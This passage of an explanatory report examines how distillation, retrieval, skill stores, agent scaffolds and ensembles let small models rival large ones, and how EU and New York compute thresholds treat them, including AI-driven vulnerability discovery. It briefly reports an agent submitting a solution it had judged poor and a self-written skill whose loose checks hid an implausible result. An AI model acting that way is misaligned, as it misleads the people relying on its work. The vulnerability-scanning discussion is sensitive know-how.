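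Technical defences may make copying harder. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) adjusted teachers so that they kept their own performance but students trained on their outputs performed badly. One adjusted teacher, with 12 billion parameters, answered 78% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, while its student got about 9%, which is worse than guessing among the five options. The adjustment had used only mathematics, but it damaged students' performance in other subjects too. These were small models, and a determined copier could filter the answers or mix in other data. The defence also need not limit in-house distillation, because a company can train its own students on the outputs of an unadjusted teacher.

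### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature came closest to treating teacher and student together. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. Its distillation clause applied if the student's final training run cost more than $5 million in compute and the teacher exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. The bill defined distillation as supervised training of a smaller model, using a larger model or its output, to reach similar or equivalent capabilities.

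The clause would not have covered the student in the worked example, because its teacher is below 10^26 FLOP and its own training costs about $1.3 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, which is under the $5 million limit. At those prices $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered only large students of very large teachers. A developer could also have disputed whether a student that trailed its teacher by 20 points had similar capabilities.

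The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected in *raise act campaign* that developers of open models would have to assess the risks of every smaller model anyone distilled from theirs. The narrower wording that passed required developers to test whether their model could help create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and the $5 million minimum kept most student models from counting as frontier models.

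The legislature removed the distillation clause in 2026. Governor Hochul had signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough, a complaint about the bill as a whole. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier text and defined a frontier model by training compute alone. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the version she signed on 27 March 2026 omits the clause. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

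New York's amended law counts compute as California's does and does not mention synthetic data. A distilled student may therefore have an even lower total in New York than in the EU, which counts the compute used to generate the teacher's non-public synthetic data. However, an unreleased teacher is easier to detect in New York, because developers with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. A teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it is never released.

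## Retrieval, tools and stored skills

Distillation trains a stronger model's abilities into a smaller model's weights, and this training counts towards the EU total. A developer can also keep knowledge and working methods outside the weights, in files that software searches or programs the model can call. The model then has less to learn during training. A model that can look up a tax rate doesn't have to store it in its weights, though it still has to work out that the rate matters.

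### How retrieval works

Retrieval starts with indexing the documents in advance. Software cuts them into short passages, and a small neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder converts it in the same way, and the software finds the passages whose lists match it best and inserts them into the model's input, usually just before the question. The model then answers as usual.

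The search is hard to run at scale. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a store of 380 billion words, split into 1.9 billion passages. The lists of numbers representing those passages would alone fill more than five terabytes of memory. Instead, they kept a compressed index in 456 gigabytes, used it to find up to 1,000 rough candidates, and ranked those with more precise numbers stored on disk. In their tests, the model received three or ten passages of 256 words each, or at most about 2,600 words in total.

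### Small models with large stores

DeepMind tried this at scale with RETRO, a model that retrieves text from a database. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021) reports that RETRO, with about 7 billion parameters, predicted the next word about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many, on a large collection of test text. Part of the gain came from copying, because some test passages closely resembled text in the database. RETRO's predictions also improved when the researchers enlarged its database after training, without changing its weights. But retrieval helped models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters by about the same amount, so it would not have helped a small model catch up with a large one using the same database.

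Later work showed how much the benefit depends on the kind of question. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2 7B a store of 1.4 trillion tokens to search. Its score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, rose from 64% to 77%, beating the 13-billion-parameter version without a store. On MMLU, a broad exam, and MedQA, a medical one, it gained only about 3 points and did not overtake the larger model. Even on TriviaQA, the model overcame only a modest gap in training compute, since Meta trained both models on the same amount of text and the larger one took less than twice the compute.

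Building such a store takes very little computation, because an encoder reads each token once and nothing has to flow backwards through a large model. The encoder that Shao and colleagues used has 177 million parameters, so indexing took roughly

2 × (1.77 × 10^8) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP,

or one twenty-thousandth of the EU threshold. Even if the European Commission decided to count this work, it would hardly change a developer's total.

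Lyu and colleagues compared models further apart in size. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which has about nine times the parameters and, by Meta's published figures, took about nine times the compute. The scores are percentages:

| Test | 8B alone | 8B with retrieval | 70B alone | 70B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions in 14 subjects) | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
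| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics (graduate-level questions) | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| Average over all tests | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 |

On MMLU Pro, retrieval closed about three-quarters of the gap to the larger model without retrieval. On GPQA physics, it closed less than a tenth of the gap and made the larger model slightly worse. A developer that has to make up a factor of five could therefore expect a retrieval store to close most of the gap on some exams and almost none of it on others. If its rival uses the same store, much of the advantage disappears.

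Some evidence suggests that better search would help a great deal. Lyu and colleagues used the known answers to pick the three most helpful passages out of 100. With those passages, the 8B model slightly outscored the 70B model without retrieval on the three sets of exams they tried. This result is only an upper limit, because no real product has the answers in advance.

The effect of retrieval on models that reason at length is less clear. Lyu and colleagues found that it raised the score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, from 58% to 63% on the hardest GPQA questions. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) used the same store with another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, and its score on those questions fell from 67% to 60%. They suspect that long reasoning magnifies the effect of an irrelevant passage. Since most leading models now reason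 this way, the averages in the table probably overstate what plain document retrieval would add to a current product.

### What a tool can replace

A tool is a program that the model can call. The model writes a request, such as an arithmetic expression, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly whichever model calls it, so a small model with a calculator can do that step as well as a large one.

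The rest of the task still depends on the model. Suppose the model has probability a of setting up the right calculation and probability b of then carrying it out correctly. It succeeds with probability a × b without a calculator, and with probability a if it always uses one.

| Model | Sets up correctly (a) | Calculates correctly (b) | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
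| Small | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Large | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% |

In this invented example, the calculator cuts the gap from 51 points to 30. The remaining gap comes from differences in setting up the problem, which a calculator can't reduce. Similarly, a code runner replaces the ability to trace a program's steps, and web search replaces the memory of facts. A calculator hardly helps with literary translation, because almost none of the work is calculation.

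This fits the uneven gains from Toolformer described earlier. According to Davidson and colleagues, that 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions where a search engine, a calculator or a calendar does the difficult part.

As noted earlier, OpenAI's o3 also does better with tools at the same training compute in Epoch AI's comparison. But the comparison includes no smaller model, so it doesn't show how large a gap in training compute tools could close.

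### One cycle of a skill store

Retrieval from documents mostly supplies facts, while a skill store supplies procedures. An agent (a model that a scaffold lets act over many steps) can add to the store. In the billing example, the agent solves the problem after several failed attempts, when it finds that the database records returns as negative quantities and that the invoice code adds them twice. The scaffold then prompts the model to write down what worked. A useful entry gives the method without the details of the particular invoice, for instance "check the sign of returned items before changing any total", and includes a short test script and a line on when to use it.

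A month later, a customer reports that the shop's sales tax is wrong on refunded orders. The scaffold shows the agent a list of saved entries with one-line descriptions. The agent opens the entry on returns, runs the script and finds the fault on its first attempt. Only the model's input has changed since the first repair.

Many companies now package such procedures as "Agent Skills", a format that Anthropic introduced. Each skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and, if needed, scripts and reference material. People wrote most of the skills that researchers have tested.

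### Skills written by experts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much such skills help. They collected 87 practical tasks in areas such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of the result. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task three times with expert-written skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

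In one task, the agent must use US streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% when they were given a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses as its standard method and the software functions that apply it. Presumably, most of the models could already carry out this method but didn't know to use it.

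Li and colleagues conclude that smaller models with skills can match larger models without them. Their results for the harness OpenHands allow a closer look at this claim:

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller, no skills | Smaller, with skills | Larger, no skills | Larger, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 27.5% | 44.7% | 26.9% | 50.1% |
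| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 47.2% | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 | 29.9% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Pro | 16.0% | 20.1% | 33.8% | 52.8% |

The smaller model with skills beats the larger one without them in the first three pairs, but falls well short in the OpenAI and Google pairs. When both models have skills, the larger one wins every time, and its lead is bigger than without skills in four of the five pairs. The study doesn't report training compute, so these results can't be converted into a compute ratio like the factor of five in the running example.

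The average gain probably overstates how much skills help in ordinary use, because the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of much better quality than most of those shared online. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a newer benchmark with no published results yet, criticises the existing evidence for relying on skills that researchers hand-picked for each task and on agents with no memory of earlier work. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), some SkillsBench tasks have changed, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

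### Skills written by models

Li and colleagues also had models write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills without solving it, and a second session attempted the task with only those skills. All three combinations they tested did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills. In many of the runs they examined, the second session never opened the new skills. In others, writing the skills took effort away from the task, or the skills contained mistakes stated confidently.

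This is a harsher test than the billing example, where the agent saves a method only after it has worked. A study by Wu and colleagues is closer to the billing example. They started with published step-by-step solutions written by reasoning models for problems in mathematics, science and programming. QwQ-32B split each solution into smaller questions and wrote a short procedure for each question, which produced 32 million entries. When a model starts on a new problem, the scaffold prompts it to state the question it is stuck on, finds similar questions in the store and inserts their procedures into the model's reasoning.

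The average score across six tests and three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters rose from 50% to 58%. Part of the gain came from making several attempts and keeping the more promising ones. With the same number of attempts but no stored procedures, the models averaged about 53%, so the procedures account for roughly 5 of the 8 points.

The benefit varied widely between models. With the store, OpenThinker3-7B rose from 45% to 59%, close to the 63% that Qwen3-32B scored without it. Qwen3-32B rose to 69% with the store, while an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 41% to 45%.

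In this experiment the store was complete before the tests began, and the models added nothing to it. Wu and colleagues describe two systems that do add to their stores from experience. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable routines from records of web browsing, and ReasoningBank (2025) turns an agent's successes and failures into short strategies for later tasks.

### Growth behind a fixed compute figure

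A store can grow for years after a model's release while the model's counted training compute stays at, say, 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. RETRO improved when its database grew, and the distilled 8-billion-parameter model generally did better as Wu and colleagues enlarged its store of procedures. A capability test at release therefore measures the product only with the store it has then. If the provider or its customers add 10,000 good procedures over the next year, the old result may understate what the product can do, and no compute-based rule prompts a retest.

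A stronger model can also fill the store. The developer in the running example could train its planned model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and have it solve many programming problems and save its methods for the smaller model to look up. On the reading of the Commission's guidelines given earlier, the compute spent writing this library probably does not count toward the smaller model's total, though the developer might have separate duties for the in-house model.

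Because skills are ordinary files, they also move easily between models. A developer that replaces its small model can give the new one the whole library immediately, whereas it would have to train the new model to pass on abilities the old one gained through distillation. Customers and strangers can contribute skills too. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million publicly available skills, with more than 33,000 new ones on a single day in April 2026. A provider may not know which of them its customers have installed.

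Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that the capability of an agent with tools and lasting memory resides in the scaffolding as much as in the model. SkillsBench offers some support for this, since GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 with skills all passed more tasks than GPT-5.5 did without them. But eight of the 18 combinations, even with skills, passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 did without them, and GPT-5.5 with skills passed the most. The choice of model therefore still matters a great deal when all the models have access to the same skill files.

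### Where stored items fail

A store is useful only if the model can find the right entry and apply it. *ReasonIR* (2025), a study of search for reasoning tasks, found that retrieval raised small models' scores by 4 points on MMLU and 7 on GPQA. But their GPQA results got worse when they rewrote the search queries themselves, probably because they could not write good queries for such difficult questions. Shao and colleagues found a similar limit in Pythia, an older family of models, which stayed near chance on MMLU with the full store even at 12 billion parameters. A developer who cuts training compute too far may therefore end up with a model that can't use the store well enough to compensate.

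Adding more material can also reduce the benefit. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Very long instructions added less than a point. These results compare different tasks, so the number and length of the skills may not be the only cause, but they suggest that a skill library needs pruning as it grows.

Even the expert-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others pointed the agent to software it couldn't debug. Skills that models write may be even less reliable. In one task, reading vital signs from radar data, a skill the agent had written for itself replaced a series of cross-checks with a single script, whose limits were too loose to flag its own implausible result.

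A mistake in a stored entry can affect more tasks than a mistake in a single answer, because the agent may retrieve the entry whenever it seems relevant. If the shop later starts recording returns as positive quantities in its database, the saved note that they are negative could lead the agent to break working code. Correcting the note doesn't require retraining the model, but someone has to notice that it is out of date.

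## Agent scaffolds and whether small models catch up

A skill store works only if some program gives the model the right entries at the right moment. That program is part of the scaffold, which also controls what else the model sees, what it can do and when it stops. The scaffold doesn't add to the model's counted training compute. Some experiments run one model in several scaffolds and measure how much its score changes. Others compare a small model in a scaffold with a large model. A scaffold can help a small model a great deal and still leave it behind a large one, so the same-model results don't show that small models catch up, though people often quote them as if they did.

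### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold starts with instructions, standing text that describes the model's job, its tools and how to go about the work. For the billing bug, they might include "reproduce the fault before you change any code". The scaffold then runs an action loop, in which the model proposes an action, such as running a test, and the scaffold carries it out and prompts for the next one.

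Context management determines what stays in the model's input. A long repair can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to drop old results, keep only the model's own notes, or replace the history with a summary (called compaction). If the summary omits the discovery that returns are negative quantities, the model has to work it out again.

The scaffold can also check the model's work by running tests, or reject an invalid action and prompt the model for another. Some scaffolds divide the task among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and input. One might search the shop's code while another plans the repair, so that search results don't take up space in the planner's input.

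METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes four scaffolds that combine these parts differently. METR is a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR's ReAct scaffold is little more than an action loop. OpenAI's Codex is a similar loop with a better tool for editing files. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main loop can start sub-agents to search code or plan the next steps. METR's Triframe has the most elaborate process for choosing each action. One sub-agent suggests a strategy, several propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex and Claude Code also have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

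### One model in several scaffolds

The largest recent effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results for the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

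| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's weights, and therefore its training compute, are the same in every cell. Its best score rose by 37 percentage points, and the better harness was cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to keep reconstructing its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize tested the two features together, so each one's contribution is unknown.

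OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's score. These gains make comparisons between models easy to get wrong. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness.

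Strands Agents, a company that makes agent software, claims an even larger gain. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. The two scores may not cover the same games, because ARC Prize measures official results on an unpublished set. Adding more software does not always help. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), an entry based on a template for GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model, had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off.

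Another large gain appears on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton University project that runs agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores of 33.33% in a general-purpose scaffold and 42.22% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold for this benchmark. In *Claude Code*, the same model scored 77.78%, at about half the cost of the CORE-Agent run.

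The Princeton team learned of this from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had run the test. The team spent three days checking his result before declaring the benchmark solved, as described in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. According to the team's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Claude Code's advantage was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand. Correcting only one scaffold's runs can distort a comparison.

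METR found no such advantage for Claude Code. It measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then randomly resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own scaffold, may have been slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

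This null result has limits. The commercial scaffolds are designed for a person to check in occasionally, but no one does so in METR's tasks. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR also considers its connections to both products somewhat rough. It did rule out a shortage of tokens as the explanation, at least for Claude Code, by raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result.

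Opus 4.5 therefore gained 36 points from Claude Code on one benchmark and apparently nothing on another. The tasks differ, but so do the scaffolds that Claude Code was compared with. CORE-Agent seems to have limited the model's performance, whereas ReAct, though simple, did not. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 also seems to limit performance, because it discards reasoning that the model could have used. A large gain can thus mean that the new scaffold is excellent or that the old one was poor.

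In *Self-Harness* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, agents studied their own failures, proposed small changes to their harness and kept those that passed further tests. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by as much as 132% in relative terms, which would take a model from 20% to about 46%. However, the agents started from a deliberately minimal harness.

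### What a fair comparison needs

A developer hoping to use a scaffold to make up for a fivefold cut in training compute needs to know how its small model would compare with the large one it chose not to train. That takes four scores, one for each model with and without the scaffold. It isn't enough for the small model with a scaffold to beat the large model without one, because the large model would have had a scaffold too. The results should also include the cost of each run, since a small model that makes fifty attempts may cost more than a large one that makes one.

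The CORE-Bench results show how the missing score can reverse a conclusion. Anthropic prices its Sonnet models below its Opus models but doesn't publish the size of either.

| Model and scaffold | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 62.22% | $68.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent | 42.22% | $168.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 77.78% | $87.16 |

From the first two rows, one could report that the cheaper model won by 20 points at 40% of the cost. In the last row, Opus is nearly 16 points ahead for another $19. But the more expensive model line doesn't always win in the same scaffold. In Claude Code, the older Sonnet 4 scored 46.67% for about $66, and Opus 4.1 scored 42.22% for about $332.

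Developers rarely test models in the same scaffold. When the Princeton team reviewed developers' tests of a group of leading models, it found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of them in the same scaffold. Using the same scaffold isn't always fair either, because a scaffold that suits one model may suit another badly. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. A reasonable compromise is to give each model the best scaffold available for it and spend the same effort tuning each scaffold.

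### Games and illegal moves

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports one of the clearest wins for a small model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of two Google models, had lost games in a chess competition between AI models, and 78% of those losses resulted from illegal moves. The researchers had Flash write a program that checks each move Flash chooses and asks for another if the move is illegal. Flash wrote a first version, then revised it over an average of 14.5 rounds, using error messages it received whenever the code failed or allowed an illegal move. The finished programs prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 text games.

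With this harness, Flash won 56.3% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In one-player games, the harness raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745. Pro scored 0.707, so the gain was about twice the original gap between the models.

But Lou and colleagues never tested Pro with the harness, which would also help Pro if it sometimes makes illegal moves. They left out nine games that involve free conversation, where no program can list the legal moves. They also removed the lists of available moves that some games normally show, which makes a program that knows the rules more useful. The results are good evidence that a small model can write its own checks, but only weak evidence that it would beat a large model with the same checks.

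In a further experiment, Flash wrote a program that played the whole game, so no model was needed during play. The program averaged 0.870 on 16 one-player games, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and cost almost nothing to run. Flash had up to 256 rounds to improve its program for each game, with the score as feedback. GPT-5.2 had no such practice, yet it scored higher than the program on five games and lower on three. The experiment shows how a model can turn a narrow, repeatable task into ordinary software, and a developer can do the same for a product with a fixed job. It is weak evidence about general-purpose work, where tasks keep changing.

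In SkillsBench, discussed earlier, both models in each pair did receive the same skills, and the larger one won every time.

### Systems of several models

A scaffold can also call more than one model. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained with reinforcement learning to pass parts of a problem to other models and tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient.

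But the models it calls include larger ones, so the result doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can match GPT-5 on its own. Much of the ability is still in the larger models. If one of those models is above the EU threshold, its provider has the systemic-risk duties for it, no matter who sends it the questions. The arrangement saves money by using the large model only where necessary, but it still needs one.

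An ensemble made up only of small models would be a better way to stay below the threshold, because the EU counts each model separately unless the developer merges their weights. The simplest ensemble puts the same question to three models and takes the majority answer. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If three models answer a two-choice question by majority vote and their errors are independent, accuracy rises to 78% when each model is right 70% of the time, but falls to 35% when each is right 40% of the time. In practice the gain tends to be smaller, because models that learned from similar text often make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share. An ensemble therefore works best when the models have different weaknesses and most of them can answer the questions.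 It helps little with questions that only a much larger model can answer.

### Small models and Mythos's vulnerabilities

For regulators, the most important small-model claims concern hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to it because the model could find previously unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic's examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a related system. In FreeBSD, a function copied data from a network request into a small area of memory without checking that the data would fit. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler and depended on very large numbers wrapping around.

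*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, soon reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, and his argument that the system matters more than the model favours its product. All eight models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. GPT-OSS-120B worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another model worked out part of it.

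The models had a much easier task than Mythos. Fort gave them the faulty function on its own and told them that the data came from the network. His OpenBSD prompt also told them to consider how the code behaves when numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, contrasts this with Anthropic's prompt, which amounted to a request to find a vulnerability in the program. Anthropic's scaffold did help Mythos by first ranking the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

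A reader then tried the repaired FreeBSD function on one of the models, which still reported a flaw. Fort ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. They found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but reported a non-existent one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Finding the real flaw means little on its own, because a program that calls every function faulty would also find it. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. A vote among the six models would not have helped, because no majority recognised the repaired code as safe in any of the three rounds.

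Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, tested three leading models and two it describes as open-source, running each model eight times on each flaw. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that when the models received the whole file, only 3 of 80 runs named the right function as the main finding. The models did much better when they received only that function. All three leading models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight. The essay on Mythos is therefore too harsh when it says that the models still mostly failed at this stage, although they did mostly fail to explain the OpenBSD flaw completely.

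Semgrep's experiment supports the objection that Fort had removed the hardest part of the task. But the large models also failed when given the whole file, so the experiment shows a gap between Mythos and everything else available in April, not a general gap between small and large models.

### Scanning without hints

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection with nano-analyzer, a scaffold that does the narrowing itself. It has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, look for flaws, and then re-examine each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the code. Another model call settles doubtful cases. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-20B found the flaw in two of three runs and GPT-OSS-120B found it in all three.

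The checking stage made a visible difference. When Fort gave GPT-OSS-20B the repaired function directly, the model reported a flaw in all three runs, but it reported none inside nano-analyzer. Differences in setup may also explain why Semgrep's results were so much worse. Semgrep used one simple prompt and scored the model's main finding, whereas Fort's prompts concentrate on common memory errors and let the model list many candidates before the checks begin.

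Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code. The scan produced hundreds of suspected flaws. He reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores using coding assistants, some of which may have run on larger models. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. The weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total. Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and he expects the scanner to miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE's full product has found.

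In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security trainer who writes as clearbluejar repeated the test on two models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip. Both models seemed to miss the flaw in a scan of about 50 FreeBSD files. But on repeated runs, Google's Gemma 4 31B found it in the relevant file 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20B's finding passed the checks in 11 of 14 tries. A single run is therefore a poor measure of what a small model can do.

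False alarms were harder to fix. The first scan with Gemma reported 30 flaws. Only one was real, and it wasn't the famous one. clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model traces whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This stage cut the 30 findings to five. In separate tests, it kept the real FreeBSD flaw every time. The author sells a course on building such systems but published the code and results, so others can check them.

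These follow-ups are fairly strong evidence that small models in a good scaffold can find some simpler flaws, but much weaker evidence that they can turn flaws into attacks. Mythos exploited the FreeBSD flaw by splitting the attack across 15 network requests. None of Fort's models suggested this, although some proposed other methods that he did not test. According to figures quoted in the essay on Mythos, the model took full control of the target with 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while GPT-5.5 did so with one or two.

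In the comments on that essay, Fort replied that AISLE's system had found six confirmed flaws in curl, a widely used file-transfer program, after Mythos had found only one. This is a better test of discovery than finding a famous flaw whose location is already known. But AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the result supports his claim about systems without showing that small models would be enough.

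### Open-weight models on cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even at its release seven months earlier. At list prices, a network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2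 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

Open-weight models can be large, however. DeepSeek's V3 had 671 billion parameters. AISI compared open with closed models without giving their sizes or training compute, so its lag in months can't be converted into a difference in size or compute, such as a factor of five. The lag does show how long a dangerous ability is likely to remain confined to a few companies, which matters to a regulator whatever the size of the models that spread it. AISI may also have slightly overstated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

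The lag may not hold for the newest abilities. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels of attack development.

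Smaller models have still improved a lot. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which eight open models exploited none of the real, recently published flaws they were tested on, while GPT-4 exploited most of them.

### Why long tasks favour large models

Open models lagged further in AISI's network attacks than in its short tasks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but a wider gap is likely on longer tasks because they have more steps that can fail. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. In the table, the small model gets 98% of steps right, the large one gets 99.5%, and a scaffold's check catches half of either model's errors in time to correct them.

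| Steps | Small, plain | Small, with check | Large, plain | Large, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 1% | 8% | 29% |

The check brings the small model close to the plain large one on the 20-step task but makes little difference on the 500-step task. The small model would need a check that catches three-quarters of its errors to match the plain large model on tasks of any length, and seven-eighths to match the large model with its check. Real agents can often recover from an error several steps later, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer than these figures imply. A small model may also do well on a task with good automatic tests at every step.

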